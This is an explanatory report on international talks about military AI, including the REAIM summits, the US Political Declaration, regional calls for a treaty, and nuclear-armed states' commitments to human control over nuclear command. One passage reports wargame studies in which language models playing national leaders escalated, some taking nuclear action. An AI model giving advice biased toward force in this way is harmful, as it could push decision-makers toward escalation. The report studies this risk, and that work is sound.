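# International consultations on responsible military AI and states' positions on AI in nuclear command

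## The forums, the weapon systems and the terms

International consultations on responsible military AI are talks in which governments try to agree how armed forces may use artificial intelligence. The current talks began in 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Summits followed in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026), with regional meetings before each, and the subject has been on the United Nations General Assembly's agenda since 2024. Much of the concern is about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of a nuclear attack, help a leader decide how to respond and transmit the orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons and some form of NC3: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel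 and North Korea. No treaty regulates the use of AI in any of these systems.

### What each forum can do

A REAIM summit ends with an outcome document that each government present may endorse. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the text cannot stop others from endorsing it. Endorsement creates no legal duty. Companies, academics and civil society groups also attend. Before a summit, regional consultations gather states' views on its agenda and text. These arrangements let the hosts move fast, but the text covers only the states that endorse it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report another complaint, which the UN Secretary-General noted in 2025: initiatives outside the UN, however useful, could fragment the field and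 undermine more inclusive efforts.

Every UN member has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly. The regular session opens in September, and each autumn the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, a draft passes in committee if a majority of the members "present and voting" support it, and abstainers count as not voting. Sixty votes in favour and fifty against would carry a draft even if seventy delegations abstained. A tie would defeat it. A delegation can also propose a separate vote on part of a text, which allows it to oppose one paragraph and still support the whole. The chair may let delegations other than the draft's proposer explain their votes before or after voting. These explanations of vote are often the best public evidence of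 why a government voted as it did. A United Nations legal opinion on the rules cites Article 18 of the Charter, which requires two-thirds of the members present and voting in the full Assembly to decide "important questions".

The Assembly can commission a report from the Secretary-General or convene a meeting. It can only make recommendations to governments, so resolution 80/23, its 2025 text on AI in nuclear command, is not legally binding. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee*, a guide by a civil society group that has followed the committee since 2002, argues that such resolutions still matter because they can set standards of behaviour and record each government's position. The group also sharply criticises the committee's habits, complaining that delegates keep to the line from their capitals and that the same resolutions come back for a vote year after year.

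The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. This gives the military powers a veto, so any text that is adopted has their assent. Since 2017 the parties have had a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" that might or might not be legally binding. The parties were due to settle the group's future at a review conference in November 2026. Some states would prefer to move the subject to the General Assembly, where every country has a mission and none has a veto, but Bruun and colleagues report that most still regarded the CCW as the best place for it in 2025.

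The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) also work by consensus at its review conferences, where they periodically examine how well they have carried out the treaty. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so even a unanimous agreement at a review conference would not include four of the nine nuclear-armed states. In the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva, a limited group of states negotiates disarmament treaties, also by consensus. The Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members, drafts recommendations for the General Assembly and has an agenda item on emerging technologies and international security.

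### Autonomous weapons and other military AI

Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade and still lack an agreed definition. In the 2025 CCW meetings, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most others wanted to remove it, arguing that lethality results from how people use a weapon and that the word could exempt systems that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that the weapon identify targets as well as select and engage them. Each extra condition means a future instrument would cover fewer weapons, and governments developing such weapons have an interest in which ones it covers.

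Militaries use AI mostly for tasks other than operating weapons, such as sorting satellite images, translating intercepts, predicting engine failures, defending networks, and proposing targets and plans to commanders. Software that analyses data and gives a human decision-maker assessments or options is called a decision-support system. It can influence who is killed in a war without firing a weapon itself. REAIM covers the whole field of military AI. The UN General Assembly has separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in the military domain, and when it asked states for their views on military AI in 2024, it specified areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI cover only civilian uses.

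AI in nuclear command belongs mainly to the wider field of military AI, but diplomats discuss it using terms from the autonomous weapons debate. With a human "in the loop", a machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Meaningful human control" means the person's role must be more than a formality. In the CCW talks, the phrase with the most support in 2025 was "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), another SIPRI study, found broad agreement among states that people must keep control of nuclear decisions, but very little clarity about which actions that covers. Calling for human control does not settle this by itself,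 because a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long chain of work.

### From warning to launch

The chain differs from country to country, and the American one is the best documented. The United States system has more than 200 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Russia's system is also vast and old, while China's is simpler and newer. India and Pakistan run compact systems close to their political centres, which raises the worry that the loss of one site could disable the whole system. All these states face what specialists call the always-never dilemma: the weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise.

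Nuclear command starts with early warning. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, ground radars track the object, and aircraft can fill gaps in coverage. The system raises an alert automatically when the readings cross a preset threshold. In the United States, at least two independent kinds of sensor must also have detected the threat, a principle known as dual phenomenology. AI could be used to recognise patterns that distinguish normal activity from signs of an attack, or to combine radar, infrared and intelligence data faster than present methods allow. Its advocates expect fewer false alarms and earlier confirmation, which would give leaders more time to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

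Command centres then assess the alert. Because time is short, software already computes each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and minutes to impact, while analysts compare the tracks with intelligence to judge whether the attack is genuine. AI might help distinguish real warheads from decoys, estimate damage, or detect a change in an adversary's behaviour that no single analyst would see.

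Staff use the assessment to prepare options. Existing tools store contingency plans and let commanders run what-if simulations. AI could propose courses of action within moments and keep re-ranking possible targets as new intelligence arrives, whereas older planning relied on fixed flight profiles. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI was central to modernising NC3. He listed the gains as data processing, faster information sharing with allies and better decision support, and said human judgement would remain the final authority.

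Authorisation rests with political leaders. In the United States only the president can order nuclear use, and in India only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can. Su and colleagues judge that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states broadly accept an unwritten norm that people should make this decision. AI would help indirectly, by giving leaders a clearer picture of the situation and more minutes to consult.

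Once the leader has decided, staff transmit the order as an emergency action message, an encrypted text that the forces can authenticate. Pre-programmed systems help to compose it. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world reach submerged submarines, and E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an attack has destroyed ground command posts. Advocates say AI could route messages through jammed or damaged networks, which Saltini and colleagues consider humans too slow to do.

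The crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. Two people must act together, and electronic locks called permissive action links keep a weapon from arming without the right code. AI could guide a weapon in flight past missile defences, or help to judge from satellite images what a strike had hit. It could also steer the delivery vehicle for the whole journey. Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would be relevant to the debates on both nuclear command and autonomous weapons.

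It is hard to establish how much of this already exists because governments classify most of it. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of advanced AI has begun, based on official statements and on arrangements under which OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories to test their models. That is thin evidence that AI is already in operational use, because a laboratory can test a model without it being installed in a warning centre. Su and colleagues examined the sensors that states are building to support rapid launch and found no direct association with AI yet, though they say that numerous nuclear-armed states have explored one. States' interest in AI is less in doubt. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a European Leadership Network report, found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for situational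 awareness, early detection of threats and decision support.

### AI that launches and AI that shapes belief

The public fears a machine that fires nuclear weapons by itself. Such a machine is conceivable with quite old technology. For example, Saltini and colleagues describe "fail-deadly" components, which treat a loss of communications as evidence of attack and may trigger an automated response. Experts believe no state operates a fully autonomous nuclear weapon system today. A promise to keep a human in the loop directly addresses this danger, and nuclear-armed states sacrifice little by making it, since their leaders have no obvious wish to hand over the launch decision.

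AI could also shape what a leader believes, through its use in warning, assessment and the preparation of options, where its advocates see most of the benefits. A president might decide alone, with full legal authority, but rely on a picture that software had assembled and options it had ranked. Formally, the decision would still be under human control. Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states discussed this problem in Geneva in December 2024. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the meeting discussed a principle under which operators would keep control over how the output of AI decision-support systems is assessed, as well as over the decision. Where the AI is probabilistic, meaning that it outputs likelihoods and can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, a second source should be available for comparison. The participants did not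 speak for their governments, but the principle they discussed is stricter than a promise that a person will make the final decision.

Experiments with language models suggest why AI advice deserves as much scrutiny as AI control over launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, mount cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful moves were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, sometimes abruptly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare runs. A 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results and found that stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. The results show that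 fluent strategic advice can have an unnoticed bias towards force, but these were games with general-purpose models, several now old, and nobody has shown that a military would deploy anything like them.

### False warning, and what an alarm is worth

Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow, correctly judged the alarm false. The partly automated satellite system had malfunctioned.

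A worked example shows why he had reason to doubt it. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and describe no real system. Suppose that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance on a given day, that the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days one would expect a single attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and ten false alarms. Out of eleven alarms, one is real. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

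P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

This system gives the right reading on about 99.999% of days, but ten of every eleven alarms are false because attacks are so rare. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the system caught every attack, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to one day in a million, would raise that share to about 50%. This is the best argument for using AI in data fusion, if AI can deliver such a cut.

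This calculation leaves out a good deal, above all independent sensors. If a second sensor with the same error rates had to agree before anyone sounded the alarm, and the two sensors' errors were independent, both would give a false alarm on one day in ten billion. A joint alarm would then be real about 99.99% of the time, though the share of attacks missed would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. The 99.99% figure depends on the errors being independent. If a shared fault, such as one in an AI model that fuses the data from both sensors, caused a joint false alarm on one day in a million, the figure would fall to about 50%. The European Leadership Network (2024) recommends redundancy and backup systems to guard against malfunction. On these figures, a backup that runs the same model on the same data would probably add little.

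The chance of attack also changes. In a crisis, leaders might put it at one in a thousand for that day, and the same alarm would then look 99% certain. That conclusion is only as sound as their estimate, and if the estimate comes from fear or another system's misreading, the alarm will seem to confirm it. Su and colleagues point out that history offers very few nuclear crises from which a machine-learning system could learn. This shortage also makes it hard to test how often the system would be wrong in the next one. An adversary could also corrupt the training data through a cyber operation.

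A warning system tuned to make false alarms very rare may miss a real attack, and states also fear that error. A government worried about stealthy or very fast missiles has a motive to automate more of its warning, even at the risk of more false alarms.

### Automation bias and the shortage of time

Automation bias is the tendency of people to over-trust a machine's output. Over months of routine work in which the software is nearly always right, even conscientious operators may stop checking it and come to treat its suggestions as their own judgement. The system assumed above would encourage this habit, since it would run for an average of 274 years before its first false alarm. Petrov later explained that he had doubted an American attack would begin with only five missiles. His doubt drew on knowledge from outside the system. If an AI model had already taken the number of missiles into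 account and returned a high-confidence verdict without a reason he could inspect, he would have found it harder to act on that doubt.

Checking also takes time. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, one of which struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The figure comes from one party to the conflict and deserves some caution, but the two countries are neighbours and the missile is fast. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its rapid-response systems. Forty-five seconds is too short for a committee to deliberate, and a person who must approve a machine's assessment in that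 time can, in practice, do little except accept or ignore it.

The greater distances between the United States and Russia or China allow more time, though some of these states keep or may be acquiring the option to launch on warning, before the attacking warheads have landed. AI could give governments more time to think by confirming or dismissing an alarm sooner. It could equally persuade a government that launching on warning is now safe, or lead both sides to shorten their procedures because each expects the other to react at machine speed. The technology alone does not determine which of these happens, because how a government uses the minutes saved depends on its doctrine.

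A nuclear crisis could well start with conventional weapons, like the missiles over Rawalpindi. Many of the satellites, radars and communication links in NC3 also serve ordinary military operations, which specialists call entanglement. An attacker trying to blind an enemy's conventional forces may hit a sensor that the enemy also needs for nuclear warning, and the enemy may read the strike as preparation for a nuclear one. Cyber espionage inside such a network can look like sabotage. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and they damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Some nuclear doctrines already allow a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks. The US posture review of 2018 kept that option open for "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and Russia widened its own conditions for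 nuclear use in November 2024. Military planners are meanwhile tying conventional and nuclear forces closer together. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's programme to link sensors and commanders across all its services relies on AI to interpret the data, and that integrating nuclear command is one of the programme's five lines of effort.

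## The first summit and the first regional declarations, 2023 to April 2024

In September 2022 the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced at the UN General Assembly that the Netherlands would hold a summit on military AI in February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), he wanted an agenda that would eventually lead to international agreements, and he warned that governments would later regret not making them now. The Republic of Korea joined as co-host. It already ran sessions on AI and security at its own annual forum and, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, planned to draw on its experience of organising a 2013 conference on cyberspace in Seoul. Korea had a national strategy for defence AI, and the Dutch government considered AI essential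 to modern armed forces, so both hosts intended to use military AI themselves.

### The Hague summit and its Call to Action

About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The sessions covered what AI can do, how armed forces might use it, and what rules exist or are missing. Companies showed their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Ukraine did not attend (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, complained in Bloomberg's *Nations Debate AI on the Battlefield* that because of the war in Ukraine, everyone present thought of themselves as "the good guy" and forgot that countries can change.

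The REAIM Call to Action (2023) has 25 points. In the first sixteen, the endorsers set out shared views and admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. They listed as dangers both slow adoption, which could leave a country at a military disadvantage, and premature adoption without enough testing. In the last nine points, which form the call itself, they invited states to write national strategies and principles, train people and exchange good practice. They also asked companies to share their policies on responsible use as far as security and commercial secrecy allowed, and researchers to study how people and machines work together. The text contains no prohibition, deadline or reporting duty, does not define "responsible", and does not use the words "weapon" or "nuclear".

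The endorsers promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This is weaker than a promise that humans will make the decisions, because a commander can be accountable for a strike that software selected. Another point concerns the importance of human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That clause could be a warning that a hurried overseer is a poor safeguard or permission for less oversight when time is short, and the text doesn't make clear which.

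Press reports put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60, but the official list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are on it: the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other five, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not, although Israel took part in the summit. Brazil is not on the list either. China signed, although its representative, Tan Jian, told the meeting that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the United Nations.

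The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission on military AI in its *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The commission was to clarify the definitions the summit had left open and set out conditions for effective governance. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

### The American declaration

On the summit's second day, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented a separate text written by the United States for other governments to endorse. Few did at first. Bruun and colleagues report that American officials then revised it to attract more support, and that one of the main changes was to drop a reference to nuclear command. According to Sterling, the February draft also called for AI weapon systems to involve "appropriate levels of human judgment". The final text, which the State Department released in November 2023,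 does not contain that phrase.

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that states "should" take. Armed forces should adopt the principles, and governments should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. Developers should give each system an explicit and well-defined use, reduce unintended bias, document their methods, test the system throughout its life, and build in safeguards, such as a way to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. Users should take appropriate care and have enough training to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. The endorsing states also said they "will" implement these measures, announce their commitment publicly, release "appropriate information" about what they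 have done, and continue to meet.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), explains how American officials understood the declaration's wording. Steene worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and helped to develop the text, so the commentary is informed but hardly neutral. The measures apply to everything from payroll software to targeting and create no new legal obligations. Under the requirement that a system be transparent and auditable, it need be transparent only to the state's own defence personnel, and outsiders gain no right to inspect it. The measure on senior officials covers the development and deployment of a system but not its use, which Steene and Jenks think other measures address.

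Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". In February, Human Rights Watch had already challenged the United States to define it. Steene and Jenks defend the word, arguing that the standard should rise with the harm a failure could cause, so that a weapon gets stricter testing than a personnel database. This is reasonable engineering practice, but it leaves each government to decide how much testing is enough, and no other endorser can easily show that it decided wrongly.

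The revised text attracted many more governments. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month. By the end of 2024 there were 58. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, named Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among the endorsers and noted that China was absent. The declaration gained about as many endorsers as the Call to Action, but China was the only US rival that had signed the Call at The Hague.

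In March 2024 more than 150 officials met outside Washington for two days to discuss how to carry out the measures. They came from 46 endorsing states and 14 observer states, as described in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The agenda relied heavily on American practice, including an online toolkit with which Pentagon staff check AI projects against ethical principles. The participants formed three working groups, which were to exchange technical knowledge and good practice over the following year and bring the results to a second plenary:

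- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which dealt with training, documentation and the care that personnel take.
- Austria alone led the group on oversight, which dealt with legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

The groups were open only to governments and met behind closed doors. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued that this let officials discuss their real difficulties. The closed format also gave outsiders little way to judge whether any armed force had changed its practice. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, insisted after the March meeting that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

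The work depended on the United States, which had started it. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an analysis written just before the A Coruña summit of February 2026, reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The declaration has no expiry date, so the 58 governments' endorsements formally remain in place, but the regular talks meant to put its principles into practice lasted less than a year after the working groups formed.

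### Regional calls for binding law

On 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after The Hague summit, Costa Rica's government and a local foundation, FUNPADEM, held a conference in San José on the social and humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, calls it the first regional intergovernmental meeting on the subject. The conference ended with the Belén Communiqué, in which Latin American and Caribbean states called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons. They also recognised a need for meaningful human control over the use of force.

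Accounts of the numbers differ slightly. A campaign release published by Scoop, *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, gives 29 states at the conference and 33 supporting the communiqué, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later counted 32. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) notes that some of them were not parties to the CCW. The heads of state and government of the Ibero-American Summit endorsed the communiqué in March.

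The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) was more specific at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 5 and 6 September 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), its members pledged to work for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons able to use force without meaningful human control. The second would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against people, even predictable ones.

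West African governments took a similar position at a meeting hosted by Sierra Leone on 17 and 18 April 2024, where members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted what became known as the Freetown communiqué. Bruun and colleagues report that the members stressed the serious legal, ethical and security concerns raised by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument.

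The regional texts are also non-binding political statements, but unlike the summit's text, they call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government that had endorsed only the Call to Action could field a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, provided that it respected existing law and someone remained accountable. A government that had endorsed the American declaration could field the same weapon, but it would also have promised legal review, testing, trained users and safeguards. The treaty that CARICOM wants would prohibit its parties from fielding the weapon. The summit's text and the American declaration do more than the regional texts to address software that only recommends targets to a commander, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply where a person orders each attack.

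The US government rejected the Belén demand within days. In written answers to Breaking Defense, the State Department (2023) said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It argued that negotiations would probably fail under those conditions, so states should first clarify what existing humanitarian law requires, and it said a treaty would need that work anyway. Governments did disagree on these points, and continued to for years. But under the CCW's consensus rule, a government that does not want a treaty can help prolong the disagreement and then cite it as a reason to wait. The Harvard clinic names India, Russia and the United States as the states that had most consistently resisted a binding instrument since 2014.

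Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly. Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, 78/241, in the First Committee in autumn 2023. In it the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of such weapons and to report on the full range of opinion, but it did not open negotiations. He received 58 submissions on behalf of more than 73 countries, including some outside the CCW, and another 33 from the ICRC, civil society and scientists. In the report, published in July 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres summarised the submissions and also called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Like CARICOM, he wanted to prohibit weapons that target people.

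### Vague wording and missing states

Critics of the voluntary texts objected first to their wording. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told Sterling that the Call to Action allowed states to develop military AI however they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* that the American commitments were among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN talks. The fact that the American working groups ended in 2025 strengthens this criticism, because the other endorsers had no agreed procedure for holding the United States to its promise of continued discussions. A treaty would have given them a stronger basis for doing so, but only against states that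 had joined it, and the governments with the most advanced military AI showed little interest in joining one.

The other complaint was that a few states had written the texts. The American declaration built on existing Pentagon policy, and its measure on bias closely follows one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles. Other governments' reluctance forced the revision of 2023, but they were responding to a draft that Washington had written. Participation in The Hague was also uneven. Only four African states endorsed the Call to Action (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe), and only three from Latin America and the Caribbean (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador). No member of ECOWAS or CARICOM endorsed it, including the governments behind the Port of Spain and Freetown texts.

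A month after the summit, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) questioned whether China and the states seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, such as Austria, South Africa and those of Latin America, would engage with the new process. Austria's conduct suggests that a government could seek a ban and still take part in efforts on responsible military AI. It was not on the Hague list, but it led a working group under the American declaration while promoting the General Assembly resolution. On 29 and 30 April 2024 it hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, with representatives of 144 countries.

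The Call to Action acknowledged that developing countries in particular needed international exchange to benefit from military AI and deal with its risks. A single conference in western Europe was a poor way to provide that exchange. South Korea had announced in The Hague that it planned to host a second summit, and the organisers sought governments' views in regional consultations before ministers met in Seoul.

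## What nuclear-armed states said about human control, 2022 to 2024

Neither the Call to Action nor the final American declaration covers nuclear weapons. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states took a public position on human control in 2022, before The Hague summit. China joined the United States in a narrower statement in November 2024. There is little public record of the other five states' positions.

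### The commitments of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the main joint commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that August's NPT review conference in New York. They wrote that, "consistent with long-standing policy", they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI. The commitment is one of nine measures for reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, which also include giving leaders enough time to deliberate in a crisis and improving secure links between capitals. The three governments offered the measures as steps the conference could endorse, but it ended without an agreed final document, so the commitment remained the position of those three governments.

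China and Russia did not contribute to the working paper. In January 2022 they had joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In the working paper, the other three states condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric as irresponsible and dangerous, which made Russia unlikely to adopt a principle from it.

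The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, states that in all cases the United States will "maintain a human 'in the loop' for ..." the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This commitment ends a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, where it is one of several safeguards. The department also explains there that redundant sensors give the president time to consider the options, and that the country can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so. Britain was more explicit about AI. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised that people would keep political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems.

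The word "informing" is the most demanding part of the joint sentence because it extends human control from the launch decision back to the warning and assessment on which a leader relies. Read strictly, the commitment would rule out sending a model's output on an incoming missile straight to the president unless an analyst checked it first. But the three governments did not define which actions are "critical" or how much a person must do at any point between warning and launch, so "involvement" could mean as little as pressing a key. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) notes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have stayed focused on keeping a human in the loop, even as AI has advanced quickly.

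The posture review and the working paper also have different audiences. A posture review states national policy, which the next administration can replace without breaking a promise to other countries. The working paper was addressed to the other parties to the NPT, so the three governments were promising them to maintain the same practice. This required little of the three governments, since by their own account they were already doing it. Other governments could quote the promise if the practice lapsed, but they gained no legal claim and no right to inspect anything.

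### The sentence missing from the American declaration

In February 2023 the United States tried to turn the commitment into a general norm by presenting a draft declaration in The Hague. The draft used almost the same words to ask all states to maintain human control and involvement for the same critical actions. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described this as a key proposal of the draft. An editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, paraphrased it as a call to "continue to maintain" such control, which implied that every nuclear-armed state already did.

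The sentence is missing from the final text of November 2023. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the copy that Steene and Jenks annotate or in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). Steene and Jenks go through the declaration measure by measure but give no reason for the omission, although Steene helped develop the text.

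The fullest explanation comes from outside the government. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) says that many of the governments the United States hoped to sign up did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. Depp, who worked at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, does not say how he knew this. He also wrongly claims that the revision removed a commitment to further discussions, which is in the final text. Still, his explanation fits with the American wish for more endorsements, and the objection makes sense. A government that endorses human control over the use of nuclear weapons seems to accept that their use is tolerable if a person orders it. That would be awkward for a party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans them. Austria, a party to that treaty, endorsed the final declaration,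 but there is no public record of whether it was among the governments that objected.

The deletion changed little for the United States, Britain and France, the nuclear-armed states that had endorsed the declaration as of March 2024, because all three had already made the commitment in 2022. Depp agreed that the deletion had no significant effect on American policy. But the United States lost the chance to have some fifty governments without nuclear weapons endorse the principle, and it could have cited their support to China and Russia. Depp proposed taking the sentence instead to the regular meetings of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, and then to India, Pakistan and Israel. He warned that collecting signatures from governments that already agree only records an existing norm.

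In spring 2024, according to a report carried by Nordot, Paul Dean of the State Department's arms control bureau told reporters that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Dean mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2022 statement also covered the actions that inform it.

### The Lima statement

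Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should carefully weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

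The two governments signed no joint text, but their separate accounts match on the nuclear point, so neither could easily claim afterwards that the other had invented the agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words as the US account after "the need to", though it omits the line on military AI. A spokesperson's version published less than four hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both the nuclear statement and the line on military AI.

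China had long avoided such a statement. Experts cited in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* said Beijing had signalled at the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had shied away from direct official statements on AI and nuclear use. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which had a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says the agreement in Lima two months later followed months of reported resistance.

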